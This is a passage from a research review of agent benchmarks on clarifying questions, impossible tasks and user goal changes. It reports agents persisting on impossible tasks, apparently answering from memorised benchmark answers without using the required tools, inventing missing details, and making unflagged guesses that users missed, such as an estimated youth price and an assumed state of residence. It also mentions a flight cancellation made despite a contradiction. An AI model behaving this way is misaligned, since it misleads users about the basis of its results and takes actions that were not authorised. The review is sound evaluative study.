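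Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure when an agent stops without saying so, which happened in 17.8% of these runs. That seems right for an agent whose user is waiting for a result, but stopping silently is much less serious than cancelling the flight. If silent stops counted as successes, the success rate on flawed tasks would be nearly 78% instead of about 60%.

Language models generated both the tasks and the simulated software, although three annotators each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

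### Carrying on with impossible tasks

Agents can also waste effort by persisting when they have no means of finishing. To study this, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on solvable tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

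The researchers told each agent to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. The false-continue rate is the share of impossible tasks that the agent continued. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate, at 23.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B the highest, at 73.9%. On a set of long customer-service conversations, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 99.1%.

Failed attempts used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as stopping early. For GPT-5.5, an early stop used about 1,300 tokens and a failed attempt about 6,000. These figures cover only computation. At a help desk, a failed attempt would also waste the customer's time.

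Comparing these rates with the annotators' 95.8% agreement on the tasks they checked doesn't show that people would stop sooner in the agents' position. The annotators knew which tools were missing and only had to decide whether any of the remaining tools could replace them, whereas the agents had to work out for themselves that something was missing.

A larger model isn't necessarily more likely to stop. The largest Qwen3.5 model carried on less often than the smallest, but the largest Llama 3.1 model carried on more often than the next largest, because it kept trying alternatives and offering partial answers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the Llama model's training rewarded it for staying engaged with the user.

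Some agents seemed to complete impossible tasks. In 91 of the 100 such cases the researchers examined, the agent had answered without using any of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorised the answer from a public benchmark. It is unclear how common this was, because the paper's counts of impossible tasks "correctly completed" are the same as its counts of all tasks on which agents carried on, and so appear to include ordinary failures.

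### When the user changes the goal

In the experiments so far, the user's goal stays the same and the agent only has to discover it or recognise that it is unreachable. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which the user revises the goal. The agent works with simulated versions of nine everyday apps, and each of the 516 tasks requires it to clear up an ambiguity, report that the request is impossible as stated, get the user's approval, or do more than one of these.

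In one task, the user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist. If the agent reports this, the user supplies a different address. In another, the agent is buying items for the user's brother and finds that the money the brother sent doesn't match the price. When the agent mentions this, the user checks with him and learns that he forgot to list an item, so the order changes.

An agent succeeds only if it completes the revised task correctly and asks every necessary question. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 48.6%, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of tasks. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 everything the user knew at the start, it completed 78.1% of the tasks, and when the user refused to tell it anything, it completed 12.8%. The last two figures measure only task completion, so the difference between 41.8% and 78.1% somewhat exaggerates how much the need to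 ask lowered GPT-5.5's performance.

Some agents never noticed the problem, and others noticed it but invented the missing information. Agents that asked a good question sometimes still failed because they followed the user's reply and forgot the original requirements. In Cariani's terms, this is good reconsideration followed by poor revision.

The user in AppWorld-UL changes the goal only in reply to the agent. In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer changes goals unprompted in 315 banking, airline and retail conversations. The customer works through a list of goals, for example reviewing recent transactions and then disputing one. An agent "recovers" from a change if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person.

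On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. An agent can recover in this sense without achieving the new goal. GPT-4o acknowledged more changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did less of the work correctly, scoring 59.5% against 69.9% on the benchmark's broader measure of task success, which gives credit for partial progress. All three models are much older than those in AppWorld-UL.

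These changes are fairly easy to notice because the simulated customer often announces them, and may wait until the agent finishes something or asks whether there is anything else. A customer who reviews their transactions and then disputes one has moved on to the next request without giving up the first. A harder test would have the customer withdraw a request halfway through, so the agent had to undo some of its work. The goal-drift experiments suggest that agents would struggle with this, since many that returned to the right goal kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

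### Helping agents choose when to ask

One easy remedy is to tell the agent how much the user minds being interrupted. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and counted its questions over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. They also measured how much asking raised its average progress through the tasks, in percentage points.

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in progress |
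|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if necessary | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

With no description, the agent asked 62 more questions than when the user was described as very busy, and progress improved by another 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. The agent evidently prioritized the more useful questions. A designer could use figures like these to choose a description, but would first have to decide how much progress justifies an interruption.

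Planning before acting can also expose missing information. Cheng and colleagues had a planner break each task into steps and an executor carry them out. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of impossible tasks and GPT-OSS-120B with 24.3%. When the Qwen model planned and GPT-OSS executed, the rate fell to 2.6%. The choice of planner mattered more than that of executor, probably because the planner has to list the abilities a task needs before the executor uses a tool.

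The paper's introduction reports that the average rate fell from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those figures match the results for one model alone and one pair that includes it. The rate also covers only impossible tasks, so a planner that always stopped would get the best possible score, 0%. A designer would also need to know how often these pairs give up on tasks they could have finished to judge whether planning helps overall.

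In Pu and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, an agent that made explicit plans asked the most questions. It did well on tasks that were impossible without the missing detail, but a simpler agent succeeded more often overall. Elaborate planning may hinder an agent when it could have found the detail itself.

Other methods estimate the agent's uncertainty directly. Pu and colleagues cite IntentSim, which estimates how unsure a model is about what the user means. On short language tasks such as translation and answering questions, clarifying only the 10% of ambiguous cases that IntentSim selected doubled the improvement in performance. Gulati and colleagues list methods that rank questions by their expected value of perfect information, choose them as a scientist would choose experiments, or track uncertainty about each part of a request to a tool separately. All of these methods need an estimate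 of how much an answer is still worth at a given point in the task, which the experiments with supplied information are meant to provide.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a check between the agent's decision and its action. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the check blocks a tool call if the agent lacks clear instructions, evidence or authority, and then has the agent ask, verify or hand over the task. This looks well suited to the flight example because the check would run before the cancellation. However, it would still have to recognise the contradiction, which seven models failed to do in time.

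### What simulated users and scripted gaps leave out

Most of these experiments create a gap by removing something from complete instructions, so a right answer always exists and the simulated user knows it. The user also answers immediately and truthfully, however many questions the agent asks. Chen and colleagues checked 312 of their simulated user's replies and found only four wrong. This accuracy makes the test reliable, but it also makes the simulated user a much better informant than most people. At an error rate of 10%, the help-desk manager's answer was worth about a third less.

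Real users may not know what they want until they see some results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Five changed their goals by adding items to an order after seeing the menu. Three changed the format they had asked for, and one asked for a comparison of several sellers after the main restaurant's site had technical problems. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

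An early question about the goal would have helped these participants less than the MCP-Atlas results suggest, because they hadn't yet formed some of their preferences. The agent might do better to settle the main goal at the start, then show a partial result before doing the rest. Half of the participants did want more clarifying questions, and two of them wanted the questions grouped into a single interruption. Grouping reduces interruptions, but it may delay the most urgent question while the agent collects others.

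The study also shows that users can miss an agent's guesses when it doesn't ask about them. Participants had the agent work out whether a family would save money by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Only two participants in the whole study noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price.

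Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. It therefore seems better for the agent to ask when it has to guess than to list its assumptions at the end.
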